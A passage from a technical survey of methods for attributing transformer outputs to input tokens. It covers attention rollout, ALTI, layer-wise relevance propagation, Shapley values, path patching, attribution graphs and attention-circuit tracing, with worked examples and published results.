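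The best recent result for individual inputs comes from images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied standard rollout to a 12-layer transformer that classifies defects on semiconductor wafers. They blanked out pixels in order of their scores and averaged the model's confidence in its original answer throughout. A lower average means the method ranked the important pixels higher. Rollout averaged 0.21, against 0.37 for last-layer attention, 0.49 for a gradient-based method and 0.48 for a random order. The model had no causal mask, so its first token had no built-in advantage.

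The result depended on how they removed the pixels. When they blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, rollout's average rose to 0.69, worse than the averages for two of the three other models they tested with a gradient-based method. On photographs of manufactured objects, rollout scored 0.77, still better than last-layer attention at 0.86. On both datasets, a method that ignores the attention matrices and tests the model on thousands of randomly masked images did better on the same transformer, scoring 0.09 on the wafers and 0.66 on the photographs.

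## What do other attribution methods add, and can one score per token be enough?

The first dispute about attention and influence mostly concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so there were no attention matrices to multiply across layers. These networks read a text word by word and updated a running state at each word. The attention layer then averaged these states, and the network based its prediction on the average.

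### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested such networks on tasks like classifying film reviews and detecting diabetes in hospital notes. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, the gradient and how much the output changes when the word is removed. The rank correlations were below 0.5 on every dataset, and below 0.1 on some texts.

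They also changed the weights by hand while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the prediction, and they could usually find very different weights that gave almost the same result. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 both times. The main exception was notes of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify that diagnosis.

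Jain and Wallace suspected that the weights were misleading because each state already mixed information from many words. When they replaced the recurrent part of the model with one that processes each word separately, the average correlations between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Stacked attention layers create the same problem because they also mix information across words.

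Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights set by hand for one text aren't an alternative model. They first trained networks with equal attention weights on all words. On two news datasets this hardly affected performance, so these datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the original network with eight random seeds, and on some texts the weights varied considerably between seeds.

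They then trained networks to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. This worked on all four remaining datasets, though the weights could not differ as much as the hand-made ones. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word without its neighbours. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

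| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| From the original network | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| From the imitating network | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to another network, and a model can make the same predictions with different weights, as the imitating networks did. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output.

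Many evaluations still measure only plausibility. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three attention-based scores with the words that experts had marked as biased, and no score was best for every model. The researchers also trained some models to attend to the marked words. Such training can make an attention map more convincing without making the classifier rely on those words, so they tested faithfulness separately.

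### What the weights leave out

In the running example, the path through both heads brings the three tokens to position 3 in the proportions 0.68, 0.26 and 0.06. Suppose we want to explain the logit of one possible next token. The OV circuits and the unembedding matrix determine how much that logit changes per unit of weight, and this can differ for each source token:

| Source token | Routed weight | Logit change per unit of weight | Contribution |
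|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −1 | −0.06 |

Token 1 has the largest weight, but token 2 contributes almost eight times as much. Token 3 lowers the logit, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative.

### Measuring the vectors that a layer moves

The simplest correction is to measure the length of the vector that each token sends. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the weight $A_{ij}$ with

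$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert$$

In BERT, many heads attend strongly to the marker that separates passages. The higher the weight on this marker, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so little content moved. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors, but not lower weights.

Length still ignores direction. In the example above, token 3 would get a score of 0.06, as if it supported the answer.

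Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed a method called ALTI that takes direction into account:

1. Write the output $y_i$ of an attention block as a sum of vectors $T_{ij}$, one for each source token. The skip connection counts towards the token's own vector, and the scaling factor from normalisation stays fixed.
2. Score each vector by how close it is to the output: $c_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1\right)$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.
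3. Scale the scores at each position to sum to 1, and multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

ALTI therefore measures the share of the skip connection instead of assuming it is one half. If we treat the three contributions above as vectors with a single entry, they sum to 0.528 and their scores are 0.068, 0.52 and 0, so the negative contribution of token 3 disappears. After scaling, the scores become 12%, 88% and 0%.

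Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa by removing the tokens it ranked highest, and by keeping only those tokens. ALTI beat the gradient-based methods for every combination of model and dataset. However, it covers only the attention block, not the MLP. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the analysis to the whole layer with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's outputs change.

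*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces a single prediction backwards through attention and MLPs. It starts from the final vector, divides the credit among the components that wrote to it, keeps the important ones and repeats the process for each. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) points out that these scores have no sign, so a head that suppresses an answer looks like one that promotes it, and that the routes follow only values. It proposes UNPACK, a signed method that can also follow keys and queries.

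### Passing the output backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the sign of each token's contribution. It starts with the logit and divides it among the parts of each earlier layer so that the scores always add up to the logit, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. In a linear layer, each input receives its own contribution. A logit of 0.528 would therefore split into 0.068, 0.52 and −0.06, which are the amounts the logit loses when each token is removed.

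Attention is harder because a head multiplies two things that both depend on the text, the weights and the values. One version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead pass half to the values and half to the weights. If $R(\cdot)$ denotes relevance, the half that reaches the weights passes through the softmax to the attention scores by the rule

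$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij} \sum_m R(A_{im})\Big)$$

and then splits equally between queries and keys. This is a local approximation. It also depends on the absolute size of the scores, although adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a related problem with splitting relevance in half. If the output is $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, a network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first:

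| Order of multiplication | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero reduces the result from 24 to 0, whichever order the network uses. You et al. also compared two image classifiers with linear attention that compute the same function in different orders. The AttnLRP scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of 0.79. If the scores depended only on the function, the correlation would be 1.

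### An exact linear map for one text

Freezing the attention weights makes attention layers linear, but not MLPs or normalisation. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gets around the problem by also freezing the normalisation factors and part of each MLP's activation function. In many recent models, this function multiplies a number by a gate that depends on the text, so fixing the gate leaves a linear operation. The final vector is then a sum with one term per input token:

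$$y = \sum_k J_k x_k$$

Each matrix $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to token $k$, calculated with the frozen parts held fixed. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, in two sizes each, this sum reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one millionth, while the ordinary derivatives did not.

However, different ways of assigning credit to the inputs can reproduce the same output exactly. In the product $x_1 x_2 x_3 = 2 \times 3 \times 4$, freezing the last two factors gives $12 x_1$, which equals 24 and assigns all the credit to the first input. Freezing the first two gives $6 x_3$, which also equals 24 but assigns all the credit to the third. Freezing the attention weights in a transformer is a similar choice. The resulting map is also specific to one text, since changing any token can change the frozen numbers.

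### Which methods credit the tokens behind the weights?

The methods treat attention weights as follows:

| Method | Keeps signs | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vector lengths | No | Taken as given |
| ALTI | No | Taken as given |
| Information flow routes | No | Taken as given |
| CP-LRP | Yes | Taken as given |
| Frozen linear map | Yes | Taken as given |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Attributed by a local approximation |
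| UNPACK | Yes | Attributed through keys and optionally queries |

An induction head shows why this matters. In the five-token example with A B C A, replacing the earlier A cuts the head's weight on B from 97% to 20%. Suppose that the head adds its weight on B to B's logit, and that the previous-token head always attends one step back. The rules then give these scores:

| Method | Earlier A | B |
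|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 | 0.97 |
| AttnLRP | at most 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Logit lost when the token is replaced | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Frozen attention gives no credit to the earlier A. ALTI can give it some but, like rollout, can also credit the irrelevant C. AttnLRP traces back through the keys to the right token but gives it almost no relevance because, like a gradient, it relies on the slope of the softmax.

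UNPACK avoids this slope by dividing a head's credit among earlier components according to how much each contributed to the attention score. One version gives a third each to keys, queries and values, but that split is a convention, not a measurement. Contributions with opposite signs can nearly cancel, which inflates their shares of the total. For example, contributions of 1 and −0.9 total 0.1, so their shares are 10 and −9. UNPACK limits how much this can inflate the credit.

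Chen, van Stein and Plaat tested UNPACK on 100 sentences like the one about John and Mary. In the smallest GPT-2, the correct name scored highest in 97% of them. A method that follows only copied content might also pass this test, since the model copies the correct name to its output. The scores for the repeated name are more informative. Its first mention kept strong credit for promoting that name as the output, but its second mention lost that credit. This did not happen in control sentences with three different names. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

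### Do the scores predict what happens when tokens are removed?

You et al. compared several methods on a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. They correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit changes when one token is masked. They also masked tokens cumulatively, from most to least important and in the reverse order. The "separation" in the table is the difference between the two results, and a larger value means the method distinguished important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

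| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Separation, short reviews | Separation, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one. Rollout scores low in this comparison, but it had a rank correlation of 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's test on verbs. That test used a different model and task, and the rollout formula in this comparison omits the skip connections, which may explain some of the gap.

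On short reviews, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, even though CP-LRP ignores how tokens affect the attention weights. Switching individual layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's improved this agreement most in the middle and later layers. This suggests that AttnLRP's softmax rule adds more error than information in those layers, though tokens may still affect the weights there.

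On long reviews, leave-one-out has less than half the separation of either version of LRP, even though it scores each token by removing it. This is probably because a long review contains many words that support the same verdict. Removing one of them changes little, so each gets a low score, but removing them all would change the result.

### Attribution through the model's own words

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become input for the text they generate next. A prompt token can then influence the answer through a generated token, much as one token can influence another through an intermediate position in a stack of layers.

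Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply the same mathematics to this problem. Their method, CAGE, uses any existing attribution method to score how much each generated token or sentence draws on everything before it. It sets negative scores to zero, scales each row to sum to 1 and adds up all the routes:

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

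Here $A$ contains the scores for pairs of tokens or sentences, not attention weights. Suppose a model writes an intermediate step that draws 90% on the first sentence of the prompt and 10% on the second. Its answer draws 10% on the first sentence, 30% on the second and 60% on the intermediate step. Direct attribution gives the first sentence 0.1 and the second 0.3. Including the route through the intermediate step raises the first sentence to 0.64 and the second to 0.36, so the first now has the higher score.

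On datasets that required several steps of retrieval or reasoning, CAGE improved existing methods by up to 40% on average and by 134% in the best case. The tests used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified description of how influence spreads, not as the model's internal computation. Dropping negative scores keeps the sums stable but hides any step that counted against the answer.

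In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method, VTRACE, for models that reason about images. It takes the attention weights as given, measures how well each vector moved by attention aligns with the update at the receiving position, and adds up all routes through the generated text. In one example, the image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest route alone, and second with all routes included.

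They compared VTRACE with seven other methods by removing image and text tokens in order of importance, or restoring them, and measuring the probability of the model's original response. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the MMStar benchmark:

| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| Information flow routes | 0.507 | 0.222 |
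| AttnLRP | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 |

VTRACE improved the two measures by an average of 7.1% and 18.0% across six benchmarks. The differences between the older methods are fairly small, and AttnLRP gets little advantage over information flow routes from attributing the attention weights. The test keeps the response fixed, so it can't show whether the model would reach the same answer by different reasoning.

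### What one score per token cannot distinguish

A better method can correct the weights, signs and routes, but it still has to turn the effects of groups into scores for individual tokens. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by a fixed rule. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time in every possible order. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, and the values of all tokens sum to the total effect. In terms of the interactions $I(T)$ from the Möbius formula, the value of token $i$ is

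$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Each interaction is therefore divided equally among its members. For a three-token AND, the only interaction is 1 for the whole group, so each token gets 1/3. Leave-one-out gives each token a score of 1 instead, because removing any of them loses the whole effect. Other outputs can have the same scores:

| Output | One token present | Two present | All three present | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
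|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 if all are present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| OR: 1 if any is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Odd: 1 if an odd number is present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A sum with 1/3 per token | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A sum with 1 per token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values give the AND the same scores as a sum with 1/3 per token, and leave-one-out gives it the same scores as a sum with 1 per token. Using both methods distinguishes the AND from either sum, but not from the "odd" function. For the OR, leave-one-out gives every token a score of zero, even though the tokens together produce the entire output. If a network computes the AND by multiplying two tokens and then multiplying the result by the third, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the order of multiplication determines which token gets 1/2.

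Sarpong and Commey describe a proof that no feature-attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. You et al. cite another proof, which shows that scores for individual inputs can't faithfully explain polynomial functions when the inputs are correlated. This result motivates scoring groups of inputs instead.

Shapley values also depend on how one defines a token's absence. One can replace the token with a fixed reference, draw a replacement at random, or average over replacements that fit the remaining text. Sarpong and Commey note that the last two agree only if the inputs are independent, and words in a sentence are not independent.

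### When are single scores enough?

If the tokens' effects simply add up, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are identical, and one score per token describes the output completely. Randomly masking tokens, as in the SPEX experiments, can show whether the effects roughly add up for a given text. They did for short film reviews, but not for questions that required several facts.

A quicker check is to add up the leave-one-out scores and compare the total with the effect of removing all the tokens at once. The total is 3 for the AND and 0 for the OR, while removing all the tokens has an effect of 1 in both cases, so both involve an interaction. Matching totals don't rule out interactions, because they can cancel out.

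A single score per token can also be enough for a narrow question, even when tokens interact. If the question is only whether deleting a particular word would change the answer, leave-one-out is the right test. It does not show whether the word would matter in a different context, or whether another word could have taken its place.

In the induction example, the earlier A and B have leave-one-out scores of 0.77 and 0.97, which sum to more than the total effect of 0.97. Their Shapley values, 0.39 and 0.59, sum to the total apart from rounding, but a reader could wrongly infer from them that A contributes something alone. Three numbers describe the case better: A alone adds 0, B alone adds 0.20, and having both adds a further 0.77.

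Such group scores soon become expensive. For a text of 100 tokens, the number of model runs grows as follows:

| Sets of tokens removed | Runs, including the full text |
|---|---|
| Single tokens | 101 |
| Single tokens and pairs | 5,051 |
| Up to three tokens | 166,751 |
| Every possible set | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

Removing pairs of words may not be enough. If any one of three words suffices for the answer, as in the OR, the answer doesn't change until all three are removed. Methods such as SPEX greatly reduce the computation needed to find such groups.

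Another way to reduce the cost is to score fewer, larger units. With ten sentences instead of 100 tokens, 1,024 runs cover every combination. VTRACE uses only two units, the image and the text, to decide how much of the total credit each should get. Let $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ be the drop in the response's log-probability when the image, the text or both are masked. The image's Shapley value is then

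$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right)$$

This takes four runs. If the response needs both the image and the text, so that masking either one has as large an effect as masking both, each gets half the credit.

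## How can researchers trace the routes and the reasons for attention?

A token can get the same attribution score whether a later head copied its content or attended to a different token because of it. To tell these cases apart, researchers can change one connection between components while the model runs and measure the effect, or split the model's calculation into parts and trace it backwards from the output.

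### Changing one route at a time

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it has on a different text. The change then spreads along every route that starts at this component. Path patching restricts the change to one route:

1. Run the model on the original text and on a version with a changed word, and save the output of every component.
2. Choose an earlier head as the sender, and the queries, keys or values of a later head as the receiver. Calculate what the receiver would get if the sender's output came from the changed text and all other outputs kept their original values.
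3. Run the original text again with only the receiver's input replaced, and let everything after it respond normally.

Suppose we change the first token of the induction example A B C A to D. The previous-token head then writes D at B's position. Passing this output only to the induction head's keys cuts that head's attention weight on B from 97% to 20%. Passing it only to the values changes nothing, which confirms that the first A acts through K-composition.

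Researchers used path patching to map the 26 heads that perform indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2. A set of components and connections that together carry out a task, like this one, is called a circuit.

Path patching needs about one run of the model per connection, as Chen and colleagues note in their paper on UNPACK. The smallest GPT-2 has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair can connect through queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 connections before distinguishing between positions. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, list other drawbacks: the method usually requires a set of changed texts, can miss alternative routes, and can cause later components to compensate. The results also depend on which word changes, since the method doesn't reveal the effect of anything the two texts share.

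### Content stored at other tokens

A comma that receives a lot of attention may be an attention sink, but it may also hold content from other words. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence of the latter in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They prompted the smallest GPT-2 model with short reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and used path patching to find the attention heads that led it to continue with a positive or negative word.

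The circuit had nine heads. Some attended directly from the last token to the adjective and the verb. Others wrote the sentiment at the second "movie", where later heads read it. So part of what the last token received from "movie" originally came from "incredible" and "enjoyed".

Tigges and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. They removed this direction from a model that classified real one-sentence film reviews. Removing it everywhere eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. If a model started with perfect accuracy on a two-way choice, these losses would reduce its accuracy to 62% and 82%.

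The exact numbers depend on finding the right direction. One method trained the direction to have as much effect as possible when patched between texts. In Pythia-1.4B, patching it flipped the predicted sentiment in 53.5% of real reviews, compared with 12–17% for four directions that other methods found. The trained direction may be more accurate, but patching a direction can also have an effect even if the model doesn't normally use it.

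For example, suppose the first coordinate of a vector is 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, but later layers depend only on the second coordinate, which is always 0. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1) from a negative text into a positive one turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). This changes the output, even though the second coordinate never carries sentiment in an ordinary run. The evidence for storage at "movie" avoids this problem because it comes from patching the whole outputs of heads.

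In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a more surprising case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" has no obvious connection with Ivory Coast, but an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia at the position of "a".

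The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the head's weight on "a" fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, to 0.10. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The stored information therefore affects the weight, but the large drop for most other countries suggests that something more specific to "Ivory Coast" also contributes.

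### Attribution graphs

Routes between tokens also pass through MLPs, which are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neurons with learned features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

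For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention matrices and the normalisation factors. They also add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ then contributes

$$a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to the input of a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes through OV circuits and skip connections. These contributions form the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features, input tokens, error terms and possible next tokens. The edges that reach a feature sum exactly to its input. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

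In one example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains separate routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right places. These features then promote "DAG".

The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. The graph leaves out that effect because it treats the attention weights as fixed, so an attribution graph can show what information moved between two positions but not why.

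### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

The same gap appears when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds this explanation by working with the attention score before the softmax.

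The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the vector at each of the two positions when the other stays fixed. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\; e_f^\top W_{QK}\, e_g \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_f$ and $b_g$ are the activations of features at the receiving and supplying positions, and $e_f$ and $e_g$ are their directions in the residual stream. The expansion works like splitting the score by earlier heads, but each part now corresponds to a concept. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers rank by size.

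They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. If the edge runs from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t \left(e_t^\top W^h e_s\right) A^h_{ij}$$

where $W^h$ is the head's OV circuit. This formula covers a single head, but two features many layers apart could connect through an enormous number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. These features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. The drawback is that the effects passing through MLPs are no longer linear, so the graph may apply only very close to the original prompt.

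### How a model checks the colour of a banana

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by working out that bananas are yellow and then comparing the two colours.

Researchers traced "Yes" back to a feature for correct answers, and from there to a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" to a feature for false statements about equalities, and then to one for statements that don't fit together. In both cases, much of the input came from features at "banana", but the differences between these features didn't explain the different answers.

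The heads that carried the information did differ. One group, the concordance heads, moved content from "banana" to "yellow", while another group, the discordance heads, moved it from "banana" to "red". The pairs of features behind their scores explain why:

| Feature at the colour word | Feature at "banana" | Score of concordance heads | Score of discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raised | Lowered |
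| Red | Banana | Lowered | Raised |

The two groups also have different OV circuits. When they attend to "banana", concordance heads write the feature for plausible properties, while discordance heads write the feature for statements that don't fit. The colour word therefore influences the answer by determining which heads attend to "banana". A graph with frozen attention would show the contribution from "banana" but not how the colour determines whether the answer is "Yes" or "No".

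To test this explanation, the researchers used the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the inputs to these heads' queries, weakening a feature for yellow and strengthening one for red. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of even one head could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a larger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because several checks must pass before the model answers "Yes".

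The concordance heads also seem to check sums. In "18+5=23?", a feature at "23" for numbers that go up in steps of 5 matched "5" and raised these heads' attention scores. Replacing "5" with "6" reversed the effect.

This is strong evidence for these prompts, because the intervention directly targets the proposed mechanism. Kamath and colleagues say that more work is needed to establish which kinds of properties the heads can check and what their OV circuits use as input. Like the expansion by earlier heads, their method explains the score, not the attention weight. A head may attend to a token mainly because something lowered the scores of other tokens. The method calculates these negative contributions, but researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand.

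An attention score can also have several causes. In a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the pair that matches "Mary" with the token after "Mary" contributes to the score separately from a pair that matches names of aunts and uncles. Many models also rotate their queries and keys according to position, which affects the score without appearing in the residual stream.

### Finding the signal behind an attention weight

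Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the causes of attention without training a separate network to find features. They split the matrix $W_{QK}$ by singular value decomposition, the method with which Merullo and colleagues split heads into 64 components. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)\,(z_k \cdot x_j)$$

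where each component $k$ has one direction $u_k$ for the query side, one direction $z_k$ for the key side and a strength $\sigma_k$. In their 2024 work on indirect object identification, Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. The remaining terms typically numbered 20 or fewer, and often only two or three.

In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella use the term attention-causal communication (ACC) for the information that earlier components write in particular directions and that makes a head attend to a token. They aim to find the smallest sets of earlier components and directions without which the head would not have attended to that token. To make this easier to calculate, they replace the softmax with a linear measure, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

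This measure can credit irrelevant changes. In the five-token induction example, B has a score of 5 and the other tokens each have 0. If an earlier head lowers one of the other scores to −4, the measure for B rises from 5 to 6, but B's attention weight rises only from 97.4% to 98.0%.

The successor, ACC++, uses the actual softmax. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe how it explains one attention weight:

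1. Split the vector at the receiving position into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Split each output again by the head's query-side directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, there are 144 components and 64 directions, or 9,216 candidates.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
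4. Remove the strongest candidates one by one, and recalculate the weight each time, until it falls below a chosen threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

The same steps apply to the supplying position, with the key-side directions. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the attention of any earlier heads it has found, and so builds a circuit from one run of the model. The circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. For indirect object identification, the average sizes were:

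| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most signals used only one direction. Franco and colleagues asked a language model to describe each signal, then tested whether the description matched texts with a strong signal better than it matched random texts. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 were interpretable, but only 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The test can separate meaningful signals from noise, but a vague description can still pass.

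Researchers using the method found that GPT-2 solves the same task in different ways depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and a mover head then attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the same mover head relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. This fits what Merullo and colleagues found, that the signal from an inhibition head depends on the order of the names. In Pythia, the circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence.

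ACC++ tests its signals by recalculating an attention weight, so a signal that passes the test may not affect the final answer. The researchers therefore also removed signals while the model ran, which often measurably affected its performance. The method still relies on a rule of thumb for its threshold, and it can find that an MLP wrote a signal but not what caused the MLP to write it.

### Testing for a known feature, and studying one head on many texts

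If researchers already have a feature in mind, they can look for it in the queries and keys directly. The contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues compares pairs in which the feature matches with pairs in which it doesn't:

$$\Delta C = \operatorname{average}\left(q\,k^\top\right)_{\text{match}} - \operatorname{average}\left(q\,k^\top\right)_{\text{no match}}$$

Anything unrelated to the feature should cancel out. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the number of directions the feature uses and identifies them.

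In Llama 3.1-8B, some attention heads pick out all items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. The heads used a single direction for each of five categories. Swapping the components along these directions between two items' keys moved only part of the attention from one item to the other, so the heads must also use other features. In prompts about which object is in which box, the heads used two or three directions for the order of the objects and nine or ten for their identity. Swapping the components along both sets of directions moved most of the attention.

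The method's main limitation is that researchers must choose a feature in advance. It can also fail if a head represents more features than its dimensions can keep separate. In small trained heads, it recovered the correct number of directions only when the head had enough dimensions for its features.

HeadVis is an interactive tool that shows how a single attention head behaves across many texts and which pairs of features produce its scores. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to measure the length of a line. Using HeadVis, researchers found that it also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Further tests showed that the connection between year tokens is strong only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from individual examples. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely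 matches what a narrow task suggests.

### Too many paths, and effects spread over several heads

Any method that tries to follow every path must leave some out. UNPACK drops paths that receive little credit, so it can miss many weak paths whose combined effect matters. MLPs and early heads can also accumulate large credit totals just because many paths pass through them.

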